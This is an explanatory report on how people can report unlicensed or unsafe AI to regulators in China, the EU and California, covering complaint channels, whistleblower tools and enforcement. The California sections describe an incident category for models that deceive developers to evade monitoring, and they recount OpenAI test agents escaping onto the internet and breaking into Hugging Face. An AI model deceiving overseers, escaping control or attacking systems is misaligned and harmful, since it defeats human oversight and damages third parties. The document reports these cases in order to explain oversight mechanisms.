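# Reporting unlicensed or unsafe AI to regulators: complaint channels, duties to respond and protection for whistleblowers

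## Licences, filings and why regulators need outside reports

Reporting AI to a regulator means telling a public authority that someone is developing or offering artificial intelligence without a legally required permission, or in a way that puts people at risk. The person reporting may be a user who has noticed that a chatbot carries no registration number, or an engineer who saw colleagues skip a safety test. What a regulator can do with a report depends partly on the person's position and on which rule the company may have broken.

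A complaint is a statement to a regulator, usually signed, that someone has broken the rules. It doesn't require inside knowledge, and a screenshot of a public website may be enough evidence. A whistleblower is someone who reports wrongdoing or danger they learned about through their work. Whistleblowers usually have better evidence than outsiders and risk losing their jobs. The same problem can lead to both kinds of report. For example, a customer might complain about a product's odd behaviour while an employee reports earlier test results showing that it was likely.

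Companies also report on themselves when a law requires them to send an authority an incident report, which is an account of something that has gone wrong. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, includes this requirement along with transparency standards and whistleblower protections, according to a comparison of AI safety laws by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models. The regulator receives a report only if the company notices the incident, decides that the law covers it and chooses to comply. A company that has trained a model without a required permit has little reason to send one.

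### Permission, registration and duty

A licence, or permit, is permission that a company must obtain before it starts an activity. Without it the activity is unlawful, even if the company works carefully. Filing is a lighter requirement, in which the company registers a service with a regulator, submits some documents and receives a number. Other AI laws impose duties on companies without requiring a licence or filing.

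According to METR, SB 53 imposes duties on developers that have trained or begun to train a model using at least 10^26 FLOPs (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer), with stricter requirements for those whose gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Developers do not need California's permission to train such a model. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires faster incident reporting and, from 2028, a yearly audit by an independent third party.

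For someone reporting a breach, licensing rules and other duties differ mainly in what has to be proved. If the law requires a licence, the report has to identify an activity and give some reason to think it needs one; the regulator can check its own register to see whether the developer is licensed. An allegation that a developer has neglected a duty is harder to prove, because someone has to establish what the developer did and compare it with what the law required, and the documents that would settle the matter are usually inside the company. A missing filing number is the easiest breach to spot, but it proves little about danger, since a service may be safe or unsafe whether or not it is registered.

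### What a regulator cannot see from outside

A register of permits lists only the companies that applied, so nothing in it prompts an official to look for a company that never did.

Training runs are especially easy to miss. A training run is a long computation in a data centre, possibly a rented one, and nothing becomes public unless the developer releases a model. Electricity use or chip purchases may roughly indicate the scale of the work, but internal records are needed to establish whether a particular run has passed 10^26 operations or falls into a category that needs a permit. A hidden safety failure can leave even less trace, because if a developer shelves a bad test result, the released product may still behave normally for months.

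Regulators catch some offenders without outside reports. In June 2025 Shanghai's internet regulator announced penalties against several generative AI services, which Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* (2025) describes as the first publicly disclosed case of its kind in China. The authorities had earlier ordered the companies to take services offline until they met the rules, and an inspection found that three had resumed without approval or adequate safeguards. Catching them seems to have been possible because the regulator already knew the companies and anyone could visit their websites. It would have neither advantage with an unannounced training run.

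This is the argument for relying on insiders. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, Ganz and Koch (2026) call whistleblower protections a critical mechanism for surfacing risks, but add that the protections American states and the federal government have had for decades vary strongly in effectiveness. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026) makes a similar case, citing reports of ignored safety risks. Both are works of advocacy, but the point about access holds regardless, because only the people conducting a secret training run, and perhaps a few at the company that rents out the machines, know it is happening.

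Audits probably help less than one might hope. According to METR's summary, the Illinois audits confirm "procedural compliance", meaning that the developer followed the required procedures. An auditor who relies on what a company discloses is unlikely to find a model the company has hidden.

### A complete design on paper: the Model AI Law

Chinese legal scholars have produced perhaps the simplest complete scheme for licensing AI and receiving reports of those who evade the licence. In August 2023 a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute, issued version 1.0 of its Model Artificial Intelligence Law, an academic proposal with no legal force. Article numbers here follow DigiChina's English text, *Translation* (2023).

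The scheme requires a permit for AI products and services on a Negative List. Under Article 23, all others need only a filing. A national AI office would draw up the list based on a product's importance to the economy and society, and on the harm that would follow if someone attacked, tampered with, destroyed or illegally acquired it. These criteria suit critical infrastructure better than a model that is dangerous even when it works as its developer intended, so a person worried about such a model might find that the list omits it. The public could check, because Article 73 requires the office to publish the list six months before the law takes effect.

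Article 24 prohibits anyone from researching, developing or providing anything on the list without a permit or beyond the permit's scope. The ban therefore applies to training, well before any release. An applicant must be a legal person established in China with a Chinese citizen in charge, and must have, among other things, a quality management system, emergency plans and technical measures for keeping the AI safe and controllable. The office has ten working days for a preliminary review and 45 days for a decision, which it can extend by ten. Under Article 29, a permit holder must apply again if technical improvements or a new group of users change the risks, so a company can hold a permit and still be working outside its scope.

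Permit holders must show their permit number prominently on their products and services, and providers of unlisted AI must show their filing number prominently on websites and apps. Outsiders can look for these numbers, but a lawful new service using unlisted AI might show none for eight weeks, because the provider has ten working days after launch to file and the authority then has 30 working days to issue a number. A complaint about a missing number in that period would be premature. A model still in training also has no product on which to show a number, so the earliest offence has no outward sign.

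Under Article 31, any individual or organisation that discovers unlawful activity involving AI on the Negative List has the right to complain to the AI office, which "should promptly verify and address such complaints and reports". The reporter need not be a victim, a customer or an employee. Article 51 also requires the office to receive and process complaints about the development, provision and use of AI, and to investigate unlawful activity. Because this duty is not limited to the Negative List, someone who complains about an unlisted product can expect the office to take the complaint, but has no express right to a prompt check.

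Under Article 32, anyone with doubts or questions about work on listed AI may request clarification, and the office should respond promptly. This may be the more practical route for outsiders, since they need not allege an offence. For example, a user who sees a powerful service without a permit number can ask whether it has one.

If a report of unlicensed work proves correct, Article 63 provides for an order to stop and a fine of up to 4% of the previous year's revenue. In translation, the article penalises violations of Article 32, which gives a right to ask for clarification and contains nothing a developer could violate. The ban on unlicensed work is in Article 24, so the reference to Article 32 looks like a drafting error. Article 61, the general penalty clause, has a similar problem, because the range of articles it cites for developers' obligations includes Article 51, which lists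 the regulator's own tasks.

A more serious weakness is that Article 63 sets the fine only as a percentage of revenue. For serious breaches of other obligations, Article 61 allows a fine of up to 50 million yuan or 4% of revenue. Under Article 63, a laboratory that trained a listed model without a permit would owe no fine if it had no revenue, because 4% of zero is zero. Enforcement would then depend on the order to stop and an entry in the company's public credit record, unless the conduct was also a crime.

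Under Article 70, if a state body does not perform its duties, its superior body or the AI office orders it to correct the failure, and the individuals directly responsible face punishment. Officials who neglect their duties or abuse their powers also face punishment. On paper, this gives officials some reason to act "promptly". However, the reporter has no part in the procedure, and if the AI office itself has failed to act on a report, a superior body has to order the correction. A confirmed breach also does not always lead to a penalty, because Article 69 exempts a company whose compliance programme passes an evaluation.

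### What Article 31 leaves out

Article 31 is two sentences long and sets no deadline. The same draft sets time limits in days for permit applications and provides for a clear time frame in Article 53, so a company that has applied for a permit can tell when the office is late, but someone who has reported a company for never applying cannot.

The office also does not have to reply to the reporter. Under Article 31 it need only verify and address the report, but under Article 32 it must respond to a question. A careful reporter would probably send a question along with the report to get a reply.

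For insiders, the worse omissions are confidentiality and protection against retaliation, such as dismissal, demotion or legal threats. Few people know the details of an unannounced training run, so an employer that learns what a report contained may well guess who wrote it. No other article of version 1.0 stops the office from passing on the reporter's name or the employer from dismissing the reporter, who would have to rely on whatever protection general Chinese law provides.

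Version 2.0 of the draft was in circulation by 2024, when an editor's note to *人工智能法* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a panel of Chinese legal scholars, listed it among several proposals and observed that the goals, structure and specific rules of an AI law remained in dispute. Version 3.0 followed on 28 June 2025. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, the published description by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, retains licensing by negative list and presents "whistleblower protections" as one of the draft's novel legal constructs. It does not specify who qualifies for protection, which forms of retaliation are forbidden, or whether the office must keep a reporter's identity secret. The drafters therefore recognised the gap in version 1.0, but how far the new clause closes it depends on those terms.

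One competing draft to the Model AI Law, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), proposes that providers tell users about a product's licensing or filing status as part of a general right to know. Both drafts are unofficial.

### The official Chinese law that does not yet exist

China has no national AI statute. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers covering developments up to mid-2026, reports that the authorities have published no official draft and that scholars' proposals have no legal effect.

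China's government has been promising an AI law for more than three years. Within months of ChatGPT's release, the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that it would work towards one (DigiChina's *Forum*, 2023). Its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law as in preparation. The 2025 plan replaced the draft with a looser commitment to "advance legislation for the sound development of AI". Zhang Linghan, the law professor behind the rival draft, argued in a commentary translated by Geopolitechs that the new wording reflected strategy, not a loss of urgency.

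In May 2026 the wording became firmer again. The State Council's plan for the year called for faster work on comprehensive AI legislation. The plan of the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which would review any bill, told departments to proceed with research and drafting but said deliberation would depend on circumstances. Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026) quotes both plans. On 3 November an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, again promised to speed up a basic and comprehensive law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported the remarks and noted that China still had no unified AI legislation.

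It is far from clear that a future statute would include a permit system. In China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), two Chinese legal scholars favour rules for particular sectors first and a national law once conditions allow. They also suggest moving the existing rules on algorithm registration and security assessment from administrative regulations into higher-level law. That would strengthen filing without necessarily adding licences.

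### Where AI can be "unlicensed" today

In China, for now, unlicensed AI mostly means an unfiled service. According to Legal 500, the country's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the Chinese public and exclude research and development that the public cannot access. Providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a filing, and in some cases a security assessment, before launch. This is stricter than the Model AI Law, where filing comes after launch, and is close to a licence in effect. A company that trains a model privately does not breach the filing rules, but it may have other obligations. Since March 2026, separate measures on ethics review can require outside experts to examine certain high-risk work, such as highly autonomous AI for safety-critical settings.

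In April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator, began a national enforcement campaign whose targets included failure to file. In June, it opened a public platform for complaints about AI.

The rules in the United States are less clear. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the developer Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Also that month, its competitor OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), treats the result as licensing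 in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore have no good way to tell whether a model needed clearance or received it, and anyone complaining about an "unlicensed" release would have no published rule to cite.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Congress has not passed the bill. The Model AI Law would require a permit earlier, at the research stage.

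The European Union chose to regulate AI through duties on companies. According to the introductory note to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, known as the AI Act, civil society organisations had pressed for mandatory obligations and some companies wanted legal certainty. The European Commission responded with a white paper in February 2020 and a full draft in April 2021. Under the final Act, a company may train and release a general-purpose AI model without prior permission. Such a model can do many different tasks, and others can build it into their products. If a training run passes 10^25 FLOPs, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks but need not wait for approval. A code of practice explains the duties that follow in more detail.

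Parts of the Act come closer to prior control. It bans some uses of AI outright, and it provides for a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before a high-risk system goes on sale. For many such systems, the provider does this check itself. A report to a European authority will therefore usually concern an unsafe system or a provider that has neglected a particular duty, rather than a missing permit. If it concerns a neglected duty, it will carry more weight if the reporter can name the duty and describe the conduct that breached it.

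## Channels open to anyone

People with no inside connection to a company can report only what they see from outside: how a product behaves, whether it carries a filing number, or what the company has published about its safety work. They also have to find an authority that accepts such reports. In the European Union, the right authority can depend on who trained a product's underlying model, which the user may not know.

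### Complaining under the EU's AI Act

Article 85 of the AI Act, as reproduced in RGPD's *Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority*, gives any individual or organisation the right to complain if they have grounds to consider that someone has infringed the Act. Complainants don't have to show that the AI harmed them or that they used it. They complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, which checks whether products, including AI systems, obey EU law. The authority must take the complaint into account in its surveillance work and handle it under its own procedures, but this doesn't guarantee an investigation. The right to complain is additional to other legal remedies, so complainants can still go to court.

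For some AI systems, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, does this job itself. It takes complaints through a web form called the AI Act Complaint Tool. Consumers, companies and public interest organisations can use the form even if they have no professional link to the provider, according to *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a short guide from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka.

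According to the European Commission, a complainant has to name the country where the incident happened and describe the alleged infringement in detail. The complaint can be in any official EU language, and supporting documents are optional. If a company's chatbot tells users that it is human, for example, the complainant could attach screenshots and cite Article 50, which contains the AI Act's transparency duties. A complaint about a high-risk system, such as software that sorts job applications, may come too early. PPC Land, a trade publication on digital marketing, reports that the deal behind a July 2026 amendment to the Act pushed the high-risk deadlines back to 2027.

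The form is not anonymous, because the Commission wants identification and contact details to assess and handle the complaint. PPC Land adds that the Office uses them to check whether the person is entitled to complain. That reason is slightly odd, since Article 85 entitles everyone to complain, and the more practical reason is probably that officials may have questions. The Office promises to treat complaints confidentially. Organisations can also complain, so someone who doesn't want to give a name could pass the evidence to a consumer group and ask it to file. The Commission also runs an anonymous Whistleblower Tool, but only for people with a professional connection to an AI company.

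After submitting a complaint, the complainant gets a reference number to quote in any later contact with the Office. The Office will tell the complainant if the complaint falls outside its remit.

### Which systems belong to the AI Office

The AI Office alone supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model that the same provider, or another company in its group, developed. It also alone supervises AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine, a legal category that includes Facebook, YouTube, TikTok, Amazon's store and Google Search. National authorities supervise the rest.

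A complaint about ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own models, should therefore go to the AI Office, as should a complaint about the system that ranks videos on TikTok. A complaint about a tutoring app that a small firm builds on OpenAI's model should go to a national authority. The tutoring app and ChatGPT may look much alike to a user, and the small firm may not advertise whose model it uses.

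Even where one company made both the model and the product, the tool's page leaves three areas to national authorities: AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules (such as machinery), AI in critical infrastructure, and AI in the administration of justice. PPC Land compared this list with the amended Act and found that the Act also leaves systems provided by law enforcement bodies, border authorities and financial institutions to national authorities. Someone following the page could therefore send a complaint about a bank's AI to the wrong office.

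If the complainant has agreed beforehand, the AI Office may correct such a mistake by passing the complaint to the relevant national market surveillance authority or to an authority that protects fundamental rights, but it does not have to. Agreeing seems sensible for most people, since otherwise they will have to find the right authority themselves. Someone who has reason to keep their name from a particular country's authorities might refuse.

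It is unclear how many of the 27 member states have a working channel of their own. PPC Land says that national authorities deal with other AI systems "through mechanisms established at national level", and CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* says that the Brussels tools do not replace national ones, but neither gives a number. Latvijas Banka's guide links to both Brussels tools but to no Latvian form for the systems that the AI Office doesn't cover. Some countries may not have a form ready, so a complainant may have to start by asking the national government which body is responsible.

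### The gap over frontier models

The Complaint Tool excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55 of the Act, which contain the main duties on companies that develop general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* summarises these duties. Every such company must keep technical documentation, give certain information to its business customers, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Companies with the most advanced models must also evaluate them, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity and reduce systemic risks, the Act's term for risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

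These duties are the ones that matter to a person worried that a company has released a dangerous model without proper testing. One channel that covers them is open only to downstream providers, the companies that build their own AI systems on somebody else's model. The other, the Whistleblower Tool, requires a professional link to the developer, which ordinary citizens, academics and safety charities usually lack. Without one, they have no formal way to complain to the EU about the safety of a frontier model.

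The tool excludes slightly more complaints than the list of excluded articles suggests. The duty to notify the Commission of a very large training run, the nearest thing in EU law to a permit for training, is in Article 52, which is not on the list. A complaint about a missing notification would still fail, because the tool takes only complaints about AI systems, and a model in training is not yet a system.

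The Commission's complaint tool excludes some provisions of the Act, although Article 85 covers infringements of any of them. The reason seems to be that Article 85 lets people complain to a market surveillance authority, while the Commission enforces the duties on models in a different capacity. If so, the gap comes from the Act and not from the web form, and closing it properly would take an amendment. The Commission publishes an FAQ on how it handles complaints and what the mechanism covers, which anyone in doubt can check before filing. However, the exclusion on the tool's main page is unqualified, and the only alternative given there for these articles is the downstream channel.

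Citizens have some partial workarounds. If the developer also sells a chatbot, a citizen can complain that the chatbot breaks a rule on AI systems, such as a ban on a particular use, but that complaint wouldn't cover a skipped safety evaluation. A citizen could also try to persuade one of the developer's business customers to file a complaint. Anyone can write to the Commission, but a letter carries no right under Article 85.

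The gap matters more because outsiders sometimes have evidence about models. In California, a small nonprofit has accused OpenAI of breaking a frontier AI law, based on documents that OpenAI published.

### Reporting an unfiled service in China

Chinese users already have a right to complain under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023. This right does not depend on the scholars' Model AI Law. Under Article 18, a user who finds that a service breaks the law or the Measures may report it to the authorities. Article 15 requires each provider to run a complaint channel, publish its procedure and time limits, and tell complainants the result. Users can complain to the provider before going to the authorities, but they don't have to.

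This right is narrower than the one in the Model AI Law, which any individual or organisation would have. The Measures cover only services offered to the public, so a report about a private training run would have to rely on another law.

In June 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China opened a section for AI on its existing platform for reports about the internet. Xinhua's *中央网信办举报中心开设“涉AI应用乱象举报专区”* (2026) carries the regulator's notice in full. It sets out 14 kinds of problem in two groups, and the very first is failure to complete the required filing or registration of a large model. The rest of the first group also concerns how companies build and run AI:

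- weak safety controls and content filtering
- unsafe training data
- data poisoning, which means planting bad data to distort what a model produces
- missing labels on AI-generated content
- use of AI for illegal activities
- poor safety management of open-source models

The second group is mostly about content, such as false information, impersonation and material that harms children. People can report by calling 12377 or through a website, an app or official accounts on the social networks Weibo and WeChat. The notice does not cover what evidence to send, whether reporters must give their names or when they can expect a reply.

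It is worth checking the regulator's public list before reporting a missing filing, but a Guangzhou government guide to model filing explains why a lawful service may not appear there. A company files a model with its provincial internet regulator, which passes the application to the national one. The national regulator lists the numbers of successful filings on its website and updates the list periodically, so a recent filing may not be there yet. A company that connects its service to another company's filed model needs only a registration, which is a separate procedure, so an app that uses such a model may be lawful without a filing of its own.

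It isn't clear how long the AI section will last, because the notice gives no closing date. The regulator opened it to support the 2026 enforcement campaign, which Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) described at the end of April as a four-month effort. At the local level, Beijing's internet regulator has also opened a channel for tips on AI misuse, according to MLex's *Beijing launches public reporting channel for AI misuse oversight*.

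### Whether public reports led to action in China

In July the regulator announced that officials had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products, and about 26,000 accounts, in the first phase of the campaign (Xinhua, *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作*, 2026). The announcement doesn't break these figures down by offence or give the number of cases that began with a public report, so it can't show whether a member of the public has ever got an unfiled service taken down.

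The closest thing to evidence comes from Jiangsu province, where the regulator opened its own reporting window for five kinds of violation and says it promptly checked and dealt with the leads. Xinhua names two of the five, data poisoning and missing labels, and neither is failure to file. Beijing's regulator combined "clue verification", which may include tips from the public, with self-checks by platforms, routine patrols and technical screening, and any of these methods could have found an unfiled app.

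It is also unclear whether public reports led to removals in an earlier campaign. In 2025 Shanghai's regulator made unregistered AI services one of six targets and had about 2,700 noncompliant AI agents taken down, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). Platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Bilibili opened reporting channels during the campaign, but TechNode doesn't link any particular removal to them. The figures for the 2026 campaign in OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026) cover 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps, but they concern harmful content rather than registration.

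Public reports may add least when the problem is a missing filing, which is easy to detect by comparing a list of apps with a list of filings. Huawei added such a check to its app store during the campaign. User reports are probably more useful for faults that only show up in use, such as a failed filter. Each report also competes with many others for attention. China's internet reporting system as a whole handled 16.861 million reports in April 2026, of which the national centre took 453,000, according to GMT8 Press' *In April of this year, a total of 16.861 million reports* (2026).

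### Public incident reports in California

California's SB 53 gives the public a channel for reporting critical safety incidents only. The law requires the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to set up a mechanism that both developers and "a member of the public" can use (LegiScan, *Bill Text*). Cal OES now accepts reports in confidence through an online portal, linked from its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A report must include the date of the incident, a short and plain description, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model.

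The reasons are the hardest part to give, because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists three kinds. The first is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury. The second is loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. SB 53 reserves that term for events on the scale of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The statute also includes a fourth kind, which requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

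The first three kinds require that serious harm has already happened, and the fourth happens inside the company, where outsiders will seldom see it. An outsider who thinks a model is unsafe, but doesn't believe it has hurt anyone yet, will usually have nothing to report through the portal.

An attack in July 2026 shows how an outsider can know about an incident but struggle to show that it is reportable. AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the public internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's Office's later *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face got in touch. The best argument for a public channel is that an outsider, in this case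 the victim, can know before the developer does. Yet nobody is known to have been hurt, so a report would probably have had to rely on the fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer. Hugging Face could have described the break-in but would have struggled to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI.

People who report may never learn much about the result. The Office of Emergency Services sends a report on incidents to the Legislature and the Governor, but it must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, according to the code section at Counsel Stack. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, includes how to sort incoming information about incidents among the choices California still has to make.

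The state's Attorney General enforces SB 53 and can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Reports that a company has broken the law without causing an incident, for instance by ignoring its own safety rules, therefore belong with that office rather than the portal. SB 53 creates no special complaint form for the public, but the office has a general online form for complaints about businesses.

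### The Midas Project's case against OpenAI

In February 2026, about a month after California's SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a public allegation and does not mention a formal filing with the state.

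SB 53 lets each large developer write its own safety framework, but the developer must publish it, follow it and avoid misleading statements about following it. OpenAI's main internal safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sorts models by how dangerous their abilities are. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI had released the week before, was the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the model's safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold but was activating the associated safeguards.

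The Midas Project argued that the framework also requires protection against misalignment for a model with High cybersecurity risk, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put this protection in place before the release. Misalignment here means a model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. If the protection was missing, OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore the law. The group later listed the release under "Evading the rules" in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

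OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards are necessary only when High cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said it had used the safety report to clarify it.

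Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety advocacy group Encode, answered that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. It also doubted the finding on autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests.

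An outsider can argue the dispute over wording on equal terms, since both documents are public. OpenAI's position on the wording looks weak, because it explained its rule in the same document that announced the release, which comes close to choosing the rule after the fact. But ambiguous wording would also make it harder for the state to win a penalty. If OpenAI's reading is right, the case depends on how autonomous the model was, and the Midas Project had no access to the tests that might settle that.

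The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not comment on investigations, even to confirm or deny that one existed. The Midas Project had no official indication of whether anyone was looking into its claim.

After the attack on Hugging Face, the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said that on a plain reading of the framework, the models involved had reached Critical, the level above High. Calvin asked whether OpenAI planned to have the safeguards for that level ready before going further, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026).

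In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times during the year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that in May OpenAI had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet the law's requirements. In it the company committed to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. The new evidence was that the safety reports for its major releases since then, including GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, contained no tiers.

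OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, however, says that framework has no assessment for loss of control. This allegation is much stronger than the February one, which depended on how an ambiguous sentence was read, because anyone can check the published reports for the tiers.

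The state did act against OpenAI that autumn, but over a different matter. In August, Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack. His office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and said it was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued in mid-November, and Bonta accused the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The suit also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026).

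The state brought the case under its laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Its opening allegations mention neither SB 53 nor the Midas Project, but they do accuse OpenAI of having "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to what the Midas Project had been saying since February. SB 53 could still become part of the case, because the unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices in general. There is no evidence that the group's complaints prompted the suit. The timing suggests that the Hugging Face break-in did, since the office announced its formal investigation a month after the break-in and six months after the group's first allegation.

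## Channels for insiders and business customers

People who work for an AI developer may have access to the internal tests that the Midas Project could not see. Companies that build products on a model may also learn things about it that the public does not. The EU has a separate reporting route for each group, while California's special rules cover only employees.

### The AI Office's Whistleblower Tool

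The AI Office opened its Whistleblower Tool on 24 November 2025. *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), calls it the world's first whistleblowing channel devoted to AI. AIWI, which supports insiders at AI companies, gave the Office limited input on the channel's policies, so its praise is not entirely independent, but its review usefully covers how the Office handles reports.

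To use the tool, a person needs a professional connection to the provider of a general-purpose AI model, or of an AI system that the Office supervises. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. AIWI adds suppliers, and says the test is whether the person learned the information in a professional context. It takes this test from the EU Whistleblower Directive, a 2019 law that, according to Koivula and Koch's guide, also covers job applicants and former workers. An engineer who has resigned can therefore probably use the tool.

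It is less clear whether people at companies that only use AI can use the tool. The European Commission describes it as a tool for people connected to providers, but on its page about complaints from business customers, the Commission refers to "providers or deployers". A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. Latvijas Banka also says that reports can concern deployers, as long as the AI Office supervises the system. An employee whose company misuses ChatGPT might therefore qualify. According to AIWI, the Office advises people on whether the channel is the right one, so someone in doubt can ask before handing over evidence.

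People don't have to work in the EU to report to the AI Office. AIWI gives the example of an employee in California, who might choose the AI Office for its confidentiality rules and specialist staff, although EU law would not protect that person from retaliation.

Reports can concern prohibited uses of AI, transparency, high-risk systems or the duties on general-purpose models. The last category matters most for frontier AI, because the public Complaint Tool excludes the main duties on models. The Office also welcomes information about other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust, so someone unsure which article a company has broken can still report it.

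The tool is probably also the best EU route for reporting that a developer failed to notify the Commission of a very large training run. The Complaint Tool doesn't cover this, and the channel for business customers covers only models already on the EU market. An insider can send a report during the run. The company might argue that the Act does not apply yet, because the legal definition of a general-purpose AI model, which METR quotes, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Evidence that the company plans to release the model in Europe would therefore strengthen the report.

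Reporters can write in any official EU language, attach documents and leave out their names. Officials can ask questions through the tool's secure inbox, where the reporter can answer anonymously and follow the case. This is important for technical allegations. If an engineer reports that a company ignored a dangerous test result, officials will want to know which version of the model the company tested, when, and who saw the result. They could not ask the sender of an unsigned letter. But the inbox helps only if the reporter keeps checking it, and the documents may point to the sender.

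The AI Office has also set itself deadlines. According to Pingen, it confirms receipt of a report within seven working days and tells the reporter within fourteen working days whether it is competent to handle the case. It gives feedback on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. The feedback may only be that officials are still working on the case, because they don't have to finish investigating by then. If the case falls outside its remit, the Office will refer the reporter to a suitable national channel, according to AIWI.

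Three designated staff members receive all reports, and the Office needs the reporter's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. AIWI notes that the Office voluntarily adopted the confidentiality standards that the Whistleblower Directive imposes on national authorities, which no EU-level body had done before. AIWI also says it cannot verify how well these protections work in practice.

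The Commission does not appear to have published figures on the tool's use, so outsiders cannot tell how many reports it has received. In a 2025 AIWI survey, some insiders at frontier companies said they wanted a dedicated channel, but this is weak evidence that people would use one. Anyone reporting early also had less reason to expect results, because the Office could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, more than eight months after the tool opened.

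### Complaints from companies that build on a model

Article 89(2) of the AI Act gives downstream providers the right to complain about the developer of the model they built their AI system on. For example, a software firm that uses an OpenAI model to build a tool for reading contracts would qualify, but a law firm that buys the finished tool would not.

The Commission published a channel for these complaints on 31 July 2026. It covers Articles 53 to 55, which set out the main duties of model developers. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* presents it mainly as help for firms that are unhappy with a supplier's documentation and could previously do little except bargain. Firms can also use the channel if they think a supplier has neglected safety.

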